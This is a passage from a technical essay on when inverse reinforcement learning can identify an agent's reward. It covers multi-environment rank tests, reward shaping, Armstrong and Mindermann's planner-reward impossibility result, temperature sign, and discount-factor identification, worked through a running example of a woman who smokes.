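The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is hard to check directly, but *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent rank test. The test uses a matrix built by placing I − γ₁P¹_a and I − γ₂P²_a side by side for each action a, then stacking the results for all actions. The superscripts refer to the two environments. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its rows are linearly independent. The rank can never reach 2n, because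 adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the agent's behavior.

For the woman's two environments the stack has four rows:

- staying in H: (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0)
- switching in H: (1, −0.5, 0.5, 0)
- staying in G: (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5)
- switching in G: (−0.5, 1, 0, 0.5)

Subtracting the row for staying in H from the row for switching in H gives (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). The same subtraction in G gives the negative of that row, (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). So three rows are independent, as the theorem requires when n = 2.

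Most pairs of environments seem to meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random cases with 18 states and five actions, and all had the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, changing only the discount factor was enough, as was reducing how often a move went astray from 40% to 20%.

The exceptions include any environment with an exogenous variable, a part of the state that changes regardless of what the agent does. Suppose the woman's state includes the weather. Taking 5 off every reward on rainy days lowers her total by the same amount whatever she does, so her behaviour cannot reveal how much she minds rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the variable is exogenous in every environment, the reward cannot be identified however many environments are observed. An environment in which she could leave for somewhere drier would help, because the weather around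 her would then depend on what she does.

Someone who only wants to predict or advise may not need to know how she feels about rain. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments generalize to a third if every reward function that fits the first two leads to an optimal policy in the third. They prove that this happens exactly when watching the agent in the third environment would narrow the reward no further. In a grid world with an exogenous wind, they found that the observer could learn nothing more about the reward after four environments with different winds. The observer still could not identify the reward, but a program trained on the reward he inferred behaved optimally in new winds.

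They found the same in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification, yet two environments were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third with much larger fluctuations. The reward became identifiable only when they assumed it to be a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment. That assumption is reasonable for a firm, but it is much harder to list in advance the three things that a person might care about. Her feelings about rain also matter if the purpose is to learn how well her life is going rather than to predict what she will do.

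### Rewards for actions and rewards for transitions

The calculation for the stuck environment assumed that the woman's rewards attach to her actions. If G is worth 1 more, she receives −0.5 for choosing "switch" in H even when the attempt will fail. But the −0.5 might instead be the reward for moving from H to G, in which case she never receives it in the stuck environment.

That reward function is the zero reward plus shaping, with a potential Φ of 0 in H and −1 in G. If its rewards are assigned to transitions, both actions in the stuck environment earn 0 in H and 0.5 in G, so she chooses between them with equal probability in each state, as she would under the zero reward. No other transition probabilities would distinguish the two reward functions either, so the ambiguity is representational as long as the discount factor stays the same.

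Now suppose that she really is indifferent, and that an observer who has seen only the original environment records the shaped numbers as rewards r(s, a) for actions. His table fits her behaviour there perfectly. For the stuck environment, however, it gives 62% in one state and 38% in the other, when the true figure is 50% in both. Observing her there for a few weeks would therefore refute it.

The table fails because it averages transition rewards over the next states of one particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* defines S′-redistribution as any change in transition rewards that leaves this average the same under given probabilities, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies it in combination with shaping. One example is a change to the reward for a transition that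 cannot happen. In the original environment, choosing to stay in H never takes the woman to G, so the observer can assign that transition any reward. That reward would start to matter if a flu stopped her smoking on days when she had meant to. New environments can therefore remove the ambiguity due to S′-redistribution, but not the ambiguity due to shaping.

The theorem of Cao and colleagues thus identifies the reward up to a constant only if the reward for each state and action stays the same when the probabilities change. If the woman cares about where an action takes her as well as the action itself, the observer can identify the reward at best up to shaping. That is enough to predict her choices, but shaping can make G better or worse than H by any amount, so the friend can no longer rely on the answer that the stuck environment seemed to provide. Whether he can tell from observation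 if the move would benefit her therefore depends on whether he can assume that her rewards depend only on the state and action.

### Similar environments, missing environments and changing people

The rank test doesn't measure how narrowly a pair of environments passes. Suppose the second environment differs from the original only in that 1% of attempts to switch fail. The pair passes, but if G is worth 1 more, the woman stays in H 50.06% of the time instead of 50%. An observer would have to watch her for about 640,000 days in H before his typical error was as small as that difference. In the stuck environment, where the difference is 12 percentage points, he would need about 17 days.

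*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more alarming example. An agent values one of two states. The observer sees her in two environments, and in both her actions have almost no effect on which state she enters next. The two environments pass the rank test however small that effect is, yet the negative of her reward function explains her behaviour in both nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where her actions do have effects, an assistant that relied on the negated reward would steer her away from the state she values.

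Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose a graded measure of how much two environments differ. In each environment, the changes to the reward that leave the optimal policy unchanged form a subspace, and the measure uses the angles between the two subspaces. One angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the optimal policy. If the recovered reward makes both observed policies optimal to within a small error, then the loss from using it in any other environment is at most that error multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the next smallest angle. Halving a small angle therefore makes the bound about four times larger. In their experiments, two agents on a grid faced winds from different directions, and stronger winds increased the angle and made the recovered reward more accurate. They also show that a reward learned in one environment works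 approximately in environments that are close enough to it.

The environments that would help may also be unavailable. Villin and colleagues prove a two-part bound on the loss in a new environment. One part shrinks in proportion to the number of trajectories. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones, so further observation in those environments can't reduce it. Environments also differ in how much they narrow the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward taught in the first grid carries over to the second, but a reward taught in the second may fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback. When the agent is a person, the missing environments are often the important ones, as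 with the woman, whose choices if she had never smoked can't be observed.

All these results also assume that the reward function is the same in every environment. Rolland and colleagues consider either several experts who share one reward function or a single expert whose surroundings change over time. The single person is the better case for inferring values, since two smokers may well want different things, but surroundings can change what she wants. Suppose she was indifferent at first, but in the stuck environment she came to find it humiliating to throw away cigarettes that would reappear, and comforting to walk to the shop even though it was shut. She might then stay 62% of the time in H and 38% in G. The observer would conclude that G had been worth 1 more to her all along. He could detect some changes of this kind because they would leave his equations without a solution, but he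 could not detect this one that way.

She also has to choose in the same way in every environment. The observer turned 62% into a reward difference of 0.5 by assuming that λ was 1. If frustration made her choices more erratic in the stuck environment, so that λ was 2 there, the same 62% would imply a difference of 1, and G would be worth 2 more than H. Villin and colleagues, who assume that the observer knows the temperature λ, show that a wrong value adds an error to their guarantees. The formula may also be wrong. If she stays in H mostly out of habit, the observer will mistake the habit for a reward for staying in every environment where it persists.

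## When the agent's rationality is also unknown

So far the observer has known how the woman turns her wants into actions. She was strictly rational, or soft-optimal with a known temperature, and he lacked only her reward function. This knowledge let him rule out "wish", the reward function her own words suggested. Without it, he must infer both her wants and how she pursues them from a single policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the policy alone is then compatible with any reward function.

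### Planners and planner-reward pairs

A planner is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The strictly rational planner returns the best policy for whatever reward function it is given, while a procrastinator's planner might return a policy that puts off every unpleasant task until tomorrow. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a planner-reward pair (p, R) and call the pair compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

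As before, the observer knows the environment and the policy perfectly. Policies pick one action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The woman's policy is again to stay in H and switch back whenever she is in G. Every pair in this table is compatible with that policy.

| Planner | Reward function | Why she smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best action | Pleasure | She enjoys it |
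| Rational: takes the best action | Relief | She wants to avoid withdrawal |
| Contrary: takes the worst action | Wish | She wants to stop and fails every time |
| Indifferent: stays in H and switches in G, whatever the rewards | Wish | A compulsion ignores her wish to stop |
| Indifferent: stays in H and switches in G, whatever the rewards | Zero | She smokes but wants nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function. The identified set therefore contains every reward function when the planner is unknown. Conversely, any planner that can produce π has at least one compatible reward function, so fixing such a planner returns the observer to ordinary IRL, with the identified sets of the earlier sections.

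They call the proof trivial. It uses no facts about people, so no discovery about how people behave could weaken it. Nor can the observer escape by working with probabilities. To calculate how likely the woman's policy is under "wish", he has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The term P(p) is the prior belief about how people turn wants into actions, and the sum can't be computed without it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further premise.

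### What a wrong guess can cost

Any course of action open to an assistant who wants to help the woman could turn out badly, depending on what she wants. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is V_R^* − V_R^π, where V_R^π is the total discounted reward that π collects under R and V_R^* is the most that any policy can collect. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from 2017 work by Everitt and colleagues on agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible in that environment.

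The bound holds because the candidates include the negative of every reward function. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap M between the best and the worst policy. If the assistant's policy falls short of the best by x, it beats the worst by M − x. Under −R the best and worst policies swap, so the same policy falls short by M − x. Since x and M − x sum to M, one of them is at least M/2.

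Suppose the woman's reward is 1 for each day that ends in H and −1 for each day that ends in G, or the reverse. With γ = 0.9, her discounted total can range from −10 to 10. An assistant who keeps her in H has a regret of 0 if she wants to be in H and 20 if she wants to be in G. If he tosses a coin every day to decide where she ends up, her expected total is 0 and his regret is 10 under either reward. Leaving her alone doesn't avoid the problem, because her own policy would have a regret of 20 if she wanted to be in G. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as near-maximal in their introduction, but their bound guarantees only half the maximum.

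### The simplest explanations

Even when a theorem allows every hypothesis, an observer who prefers simple ones can often still choose among them. Planners that ignore the reward function look contrived, so a preference for simplicity might rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A prior based on this measure halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

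They then build three degenerate pairs from the policy π.

- The indifferent pair (p_π, 0) combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero everywhere.
- The greedy pair (p_g, R_π) uses a reward function R_π that gives 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other. The planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The anti-greedy pair (−p_g, −R_π) reverses both signs, so the agent takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The negative of a planner p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R).

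In the two-state example, R_π equals "pleasure", and −R_π equals "wish" with 1 subtracted from every entry. With a policy this short, a degenerate explanation can look like an ordinary one, but the difference is obvious over a whole life. If a woman misspells a word in a letter to her doctor, R_π gives her a reward of 1 for the misspelling because that is what she wrote.

The proof that these pairs are simple starts from any compatible pair (p, R). Applying p to R gives π, and a few more steps turn π into each degenerate pair. Most programming languages can express these steps briefly. Finding the action with the highest reward, for example, takes only a short loop. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if neither these constructions nor reversing the signs of a pair adds more than c bits to the length of the program. In such a language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits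 longer than the shortest compatible pair, so all three are among the simplest explanations of the behaviour.

If (p, R) is compatible with π, so is the negated pair (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Negating twice restores the original pair, so under the same condition the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot reliably distinguish what the woman wants from its opposite.

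Both results depend on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the right planner-reward pair and everything else takes millions of digits. The complexities assigned by any two languages differ by at most a constant, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and define a reasonable language as one with a c "that we feel is intuitively low enough". This seems a mild condition, since the designer of the exceptional language would have to know the woman's values before writing it.

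The size of c still matters, because if c is 10, a simplicity prior can favour one pair over its negative by up to about 1,000 to 1, which most people would call strong evidence. But which pair it favours would depend on the language. A language with a built-in command for finding the smallest number in a list, but none for finding the largest, could favour the contrary planner, and the woman's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one language to another.

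### Is the right pair more complex than the degenerate ones?

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum complexity, but they don't show whether a reasonable pair is simpler still. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it fits human judgements about what is rational and what is a mistake. They believe such a pair is not close to the simplest, but they label this claim a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

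Their main argument is that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of information about mistakes, because it determines how far, in every state, the person's behaviour falls short of what she wants. Psychologists have found, for instance, that the last digits of people's social security numbers can change how much they are willing to pay for goods, even though the digits are irrelevant to what the goods are worth. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it varies between people. The indifferent and greedy pairs contain no such detail, because under them the person never falls short of what she wants.

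They also argue that this information goes beyond what the policy contains, since people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts are mistakes. They cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. In a 1974 study of gambles that test a standard axiom of rational choice, participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple rule for deriving people's wants from their behaviour.

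None of this establishes the conjecture. A reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, because human behaviour is complex too. Extra information also does not always require a longer program. The laws of motion can be the shortest way to produce a list of a planet's past positions. Yet they also determine where the planet would have gone if it had started elsewhere, which the list does not. If the woman's brain really does weigh up rewards and then plan badly, the shortest program for her behaviour might do the same. The degenerate pairs, which have to be built from her policy, would then be slightly longer than the right pair.

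Armstrong and Mindermann's point about mistakes gives a partial answer. A program that produces both the woman's policy and her mistakes must be longer than one that produces the policy alone, unless some short rule extracts the mistakes from the policy. Nobody has found such a rule, which suggests that none exists, but short rules can go undiscovered for a long time, as the laws of motion did. The shortest program for a brain also may not divide into a planner and a reward function. One reader of Armstrong's post on the same theorem objects that if the agent was not built from these two parts, no decomposition is true, though some are useful.

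The conjecture is the weakest step in the argument, but the result about opposite values does not depend on it. Even if the right pair is the simplest, the description of its negative is at most c bits longer.

### Why more environments do not settle it

When the planner is known, two well-chosen environments are often enough to identify the reward function up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann state in their abstract that observing the agent in more environments cannot resolve the ambiguity between planners and rewards, but in the body they write more cautiously that it "cannot necessarily" do so. They don't prove the result separately for several environments, but their existing proof covers that case with a change of notation.

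Suppose the observer watches the woman in ten environments. These can be combined into one large environment by numbering them from 1 to 10 and replacing each state s with the pair (e, s), where e is the environment's number and never changes. Her behaviour in all ten is then a single policy in the large environment. The first theorem holds for any environment, so every reward function still fits.

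This argument allows the reward to depend on e, so the woman could want different things in each environment. Comparing environments was informative earlier only because her reward function had to stay the same across them. The observer can impose that condition here too: R((e, s), a) = R(s, a) for every e.

The indifferent pair is still possible, because zero is the same reward function everywhere and the planner returns what she did in each environment. The same planner works with "wish" or any other shared reward function, so the first theorem holds even under this condition. The negated pair is also still possible, because if (p, R) fits her behaviour in all ten environments, so does (−p, −R), and −R is the same function everywhere if R is.

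The greedy pair generally fails. Suppose the woman stays in H at home but decides to quit when she enters a clinic where relapse is impossible. The greedy planner considers only each action's immediate reward, which is the same in both places, so it must choose the same action in both unless the rewards are tied. To fit her behaviour, R_π would have to reward staying in H at home and quitting in the clinic, which would require two different reward functions. The anti-greedy pair fails for the same reason.

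The condition also makes strict rationality testable. Suppose the woman is offered two options at a time and chooses cigarettes over patches, patches over nothing, and nothing over cigarettes. A shared reward function can make all three choices rational only if it rates the three options equally. Observing more environments can therefore rule out some planner-reward pairs, but not the negated pair, which makes the same predictions as the original in every environment, observed or not.

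In Armstrong's example, the observer knows a machine's whole program. The machine presses the left button at first, then switches between left and right each time someone else presses a third button, X. Perhaps it wants to press the left button and X acts like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the right button and X frees it from a social obligation. Or perhaps X changes which button it enjoys pressing. If we treat the two settings of X as two environments and assume the same reward function in both, we rule out only the last explanation, and the observer must still decide which button the machine wants to press.

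For people, requiring a shared reward function may be a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann consider manipulative advertisements. If a tobacco advertisement leads a woman to resume smoking, she may be rationally pursuing a new taste, or the advertisement may have overridden wants that never changed. Each account corresponds to a different planner-reward pair, and both pairs fit her behaviour. They define overriding a person's reward function as putting her in a situation where her behaviour has high regret according to that function. Whether the advertisement overrode anything therefore depends on which pair the observer chooses. They add that the definition has no natural zero, so failing to make an irrational person perfectly rational also counts as overriding her reward function.

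### The sign of the temperature

The contrary planner can seem too strange to take seriously, but the soft-optimal model contains a version of it. For a soft-optimal agent with temperature λ and value function v, the formula of Cao and colleagues is

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Multiply both sides by any nonzero number c:

c r(s, a) = (cλ) log π(a | s) + c v(s) − γE[c v(s′)].

This is the same formula with temperature cλ, reward function cr and value function cv. The policy π is unchanged because the agent's choice probabilities depend only on Q(s, a)/λ, and multiplying both Q and λ by c does not change this ratio. This holds for any transition probabilities and discount factor, so replacing (λ, r) with (cλ, cr) leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged in every environment.

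A positive c changes only the units, which is representational ambiguity and does no harm. With c = −1 the temperature becomes negative, so the choice rule gives higher probabilities to actions with lower Q-values and describes an agent who tends to do what is worst for her. Every reward also changes sign, so the two reversals cancel and the choice probabilities stay the same.

The woman in the earlier example tosses a coin every day when γ = 0.5, and stays in H 62% of the time in the stuck environment, where her actions have no effect. With λ = 1, the observer concluded that G was worth 1 more to her than H. The table shows this solution and those for c = 2 and c = −1.

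| | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for switching from H to G | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Reward for staying in G | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Reward for switching from G to H | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Value of G minus value of H | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Probability of "stay" in the original environment | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of "stay" in H, stuck environment | 62% | 62% | 62% |
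| Probability of "stay" in G, stuck environment | 38% | 38% | 38% |

The column for λ = −1 contains the rewards that make H worth 1 more than G. The stuck environment ruled these rewards out when λ was 1, because they predicted that she would stay in H only 38% of the time. With λ = −1 they predict 62%, which matches the observed rate. A friend who could move her to G overnight would help her if λ is 1 and harm her if λ is −1, and he cannot determine which is true from any record of her choices.

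Only the assumption that λ is greater than 0 rules out the reversed solution. Cao and colleagues build this assumption into their model, as do most others who use the soft-optimal agent. It is easy to accept for a person's life as a whole, because someone who ate, kept warm and avoided traffic while trying to do the opposite would be very strange.

The premise is much less secure for a single part of life. A soft-optimal woman with "wish" as her reward function and a positive temperature would leave H more often than she stayed. Applying the premise to her smoking therefore means assuming that she does not really want to stop. But she might be rational at work and act against her wishes about cigarettes, and a premise about her life as a whole would not exclude this.

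Looking inside the agent does not automatically reveal the sign of its reward either. A reader's comment on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* describes a chess program that picks the move with the highest score. A second program reverses the sign of every score and picks the move with the lowest. If the second program runs on a computer that uses the opposite convention for storing positive and negative numbers, the same wires carry the same signals as in the original machine, so whether the machine seeks wins or avoids them depends on how someone describes it.

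The same reader doubts that this carries over to people. He suggests that misery is bad in itself, so good and bad experiences may differ physically in a way that two labels for the same number do not. He may well be right, but an observer who used evidence of misery to determine the sign of the reward would be relying on an assumption about how feelings relate to values, and that assumption does not follow from a preference for simplicity.

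### Better rules for choosing a pair

In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, one measure of simplicity, and does not clearly extend to the methods machine learning uses to discourage complicated models. He still takes the result as a sign that those methods would also be insufficient.

Armstrong and Mindermann examine several alternatives, one of which counts a program's running time as well as its length. This seems to penalize the greedy pair, which has to recompute the woman's choice for every action it compares. The indifferent pair computes her choice only once, so it stays among the simplest. If planners can read the program that computes the reward, rather than just its output, a short addition makes the greedy pair almost as fast.

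Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, since the greedy planner and the zero reward are both about as simple as possible. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But an observer could still explain the woman's behavior on weekdays with the indifferent pair and on weekends with the greedy pair, then adjust the division until the planner and reward were equally complex. None of these rules addresses the negated pair, which adds a minus sign to both the planner and the reward.

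A more promising idea is to compare the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the behaviour it explains. "Win at chess" is a short description, but any program that plays like a grandmaster is either long or slow. A policy serves a goal U with strength at least g if every policy that achieves U at least as well has a complexity of at least C(U) + g. The complexity measure C counts both length and computing time, and a full definition adds a term for the complexity of the agent's beliefs.

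This test rejects the degenerate explanations. The reward function R_π is about as complex as the policy itself, so g is close to zero. Under the zero reward, every policy does equally well, including the trivial policy of always staying put. The test also rejects the negation of a competent agent's reward function, since almost any simple policy would score higher under it than the agent's own policy does.

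The test succeeds because it is based on attributing to agents the goals that their behaviour serves well, which assumes something about their competence. "Wish" fails the test because the simple policy of quitting serves it better than what the woman does. If she is ingenious at getting cigarettes in a hospital, that will only strengthen the test's conclusion that she wants them. It is also only a conjecture that a high enough g would single out one goal.

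*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) addresses how far a system pursues any goal, rather than which goal it pursues. It describes earlier work by Orseau and colleagues that combines a prior in favour of simple goals with a model in which the agent usually takes the best action and occasionally acts at random. That model assumes, before any data are observed, that the agent is maximising its reward rather than minimising it.

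Another reply is that a few obvious constraints would be enough. A reader of Armstrong's post describes picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argues that any reward function that prefers the stabbing is clearly wrong, and that many such examples would rule out most of the dangerous candidates. Armstrong agrees that a few constraints exclude the degenerate pairs, but says that very many other wrong reward functions remain, and that ruling them all out would amount to writing the right one by hand.

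The discussion did not settle how many examples would be enough. Another reader raised a problem with the constraint that people must be better than chance at getting what they want. If human actions are making a terrible future more likely, for reasons nobody yet understands, a program with this constraint would infer that people want that future.

### Normative assumptions

The most natural objection is that people infer what others want every day. A nurse who watches the woman throw away her cigarettes in the morning and buy more in the afternoon will probably conclude that she is trying to stop, and the woman will probably agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about such cases must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which are premises about which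 rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Examples include "the temperature is positive" and "what she does during a craving is a mistake".

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* attributes the agreement to evolution, which gave people similar assumptions about one another and about themselves. Its example is a team of programmers who want to remove clickbait from a social network. Clickbait is roughly what people are likely to click on but would not really want to see, so its definition separates behaviour from preference. The programmers rely on their own sense of what users want when they choose the first examples, label doubtful ones and correct results that look wrong. Programmers who train a program to recognize dogs make similar choices, but they are approximating a fairly objective category.

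This method can work well as long as the programmers and users share the relevant assumptions. According to the post, it is likely to fail when circumstances change, because human assumptions about preferences are a collection of evolved habits rather than a single rule that a program could extend to new cases. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. Two nurses who separately reach the same view of the woman do not provide independent evidence if they both inherited the same way of interpreting her.

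Accurate prediction does not remove the need for these assumptions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes an AI system with access to every video feed in the world and perfect predictions of human behaviour, and argues that it could still conclude, without error, that people are fully rational. Any planner-reward pair compatible with human behaviour is enough for prediction. The post distinguishes this from interpreting people in order to satisfy their preferences, where the choice of pair determines what counts as success.

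Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate one possible source of normative assumptions with a poker game. Alice calls with a strong hand, although Bob is betting very confidently. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to please him by losing and have judged from his manner that he would probably win.

In that hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and each fits Alice's choice. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but would still have to assume that the variable labelled as that chance represents it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will let an observer infer the rest.

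## What can be learned once the possible planners are restricted

An observer who allows any planner can fit any reward function to the woman's behaviour. In practice, economists and computer scientists allow only a family of planners that differ in a few numbers, such as a discount factor or the strength of a bias, and estimate those numbers together with the reward. With this restriction, they can often learn from data how a person plans, but they have more difficulty learning which features of her planning are mistakes.

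### Reading a discount factor from delayed choices

Suppose a clinic can put the woman in whichever state she asks for, H or G, and that asking costs her nothing. When her choice takes effect the next day, she picks G 69% of the time. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of 0.69/0.31, are 0.8. When the choice takes effect one day later than that, and the day in between is the same either way, she picks G 60% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.4. For a soft-optimal agent, the log-odds equal the difference in value between the two options divided by the temperature λ. If being in G is worth Δ more to her than being in H, then

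γΔ/λ = 0.8 and γ²Δ/λ = 0.4.

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels Δ and λ and gives γ = 0.5, so the observer learns her discount factor without knowing either. The result is the same whether λ is 1 or −1, so he still can't tell from it whether G is better for her.

The calculation assumes that asking for G has no reward of its own. Suppose it has some reward d, perhaps because a nurse is watching. With λ = 1, the equations become d + γΔ = 0.8 and d + γ²Δ = 0.4, which have a solution for every γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, d is −3.2 and Δ is about 4.44. An observer who had assumed γ = 0.9 would conclude that she hates asking for G, when she may not mind at all. Data from a third delay would help identify γ if d stays the same, because the log-odds at that delay would be 0.2 if γ is 0.5 and 0.04 if γ is 0.9.

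In economics, an exclusion restriction is an assumption that some change in circumstances affects what a person can expect later but not her reward now. Abbring and Daljord (2018) explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that without one, every discount factor can be paired with a reward function that reproduces the observed choices exactly. Researchers therefore usually set the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95. Each exclusion restriction supplies an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown.

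One of their examples comes from American drug insurance. In the data they describe, patients paid 25% of the cost of further prescriptions until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full cost until it reached $5,726. Suppose a drug is worth the same to a patient whether she has spent $2,000 so far or $2,400. If she ignores the future, she will cut back only once the higher price applies, but if she looks ahead, she will start cutting back before then.

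But a single equation can have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord construct a case with three states and two actions in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. In the clinic example, Δ was the same in both equations, but in general the value of the future also depends on how heavily the agent discounts it. An agent that discounts the future heavily can therefore respond as strongly as one that discounts it lightly, if more is at stake in its future. They prove that only finitely many discount factors fit, leaving aside values very close to 1. In the standard model of when to replace a bus engine, only one fits, because a new engine resets the mileage to zero and the future after a replacement is the same whatever the mileage was before.

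Another approach is to compare people who want the same thing but look ahead by different amounts. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of intensive care teams, some of which take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. If the observer knows each team's discount factor, he can typically use the theorem of Cao and colleagues to identify the shared reward up to a constant. Yao and colleagues show that if he assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits, or only one fits up to a constant, and that one may be wrong.

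In experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit the experts' behavior. Counting the unknowns suggests why. Three experts on a grid of 100 squares with five actions supply 1,200 independent action probabilities. If rewards depend only on the square, the observer has to explain these with 100 rewards and three discount factors, so most wrong guesses about the discount factors will fail. This works only if the experts share a reward function.

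### What a good fit shows

A good fit in a single environment is no evidence for the soft-optimal model, because the model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. For example, it could perfectly fit the behavior of a woman who did the opposite of what she wanted nine times out of ten. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the method would still return a well-defined reward function, but that this might not be her actual reward function.

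A flexible reward function can also reflect facts that have nothing to do with what people want. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that these can include congestion, unavailable options, and errors in the recorded routes. An observer who does not know that a bridge was closed all year will conclude that drivers dislike it.

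*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical version of the problem. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure (25% of the total) and treatment B to the rest, but the hospital's data do not include blood pressure. An analyst who sees only the treatments may conclude that B is better and that the doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time. Under the soft-optimal model with λ = 1, B would be worth log 3 ≈ 1.10 more than A for every patient. But the doctors may be making no mistakes. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between these accounts depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more. They choose to trust the doctors, and calculate the least missing information that would make the recorded decisions look optimal.

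Data from another environment could distinguish the two accounts in this case. In a ward where half the patients have low blood pressure, the analyst's model still predicts treatment B 75% of the time, while someone who trusts the doctors would predict 50%. If the doctors use B half the time, the combination of a soft-optimal planner and a single reward function for all patients is wrong. But the analyst could not tell from that result alone which part to give up.

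The same thing can happen with the woman who tossed a coin every day in her original environment. In the stuck environment, where her actions have no effect, the soft-optimal model predicts that if she stays more than half the time in H, she stays less than half the time in G. Suppose she stays 62% of the time in both. Then no shared reward function for states and actions can explain her behaviour, for any γ and λ. She may dislike trying and failing, so that a failed attempt has a reward of −0.5. Or she may be indifferent to everything and have a planner that is biased towards doing nothing when her actions have no effect. Both explanations fit both environments exactly, but only the first attributes her behaviour to a preference.

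Abbring and Daljord reach a similar conclusion about exclusion restrictions. Sometimes no discount factor is compatible with a false restriction, so the observer can tell that it is false. But sometimes a discount factor does fit, and the observer gets a wrong answer without knowing it. Abbring and Daljord say the observer must then defend the restriction on grounds other than the data.

Some wrong assumptions about the planner do more damage than others, and Skalse and Abate study this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A wrong temperature with the right sign only rescales the inferred reward. A wrong discount factor is more serious because it can change which policies the inferred reward favours. In the clinic example, it made the woman appear to have a strong aversion that she may not have had.

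### Inferring biases and rewards together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, was an early attempt to infer a bias and a reward function from the same few actions. Its agents choose noisily and weight a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). With a large enough k, such an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Naive agents do not foresee that they will change their minds, while sophisticated agents foresee it and plan around it.

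In one example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so her behaviour makes no sense whether she wanted doughnuts or the cafe. Under the model, either she is naive or her choices are very noisy. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passed the shop. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

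The model can infer that an agent prefers the option it chose less often. When an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the cafe visit to noise. The 0.59 probability is not much better than even, but it rose when the researchers gave less prior weight to very noisy agents.

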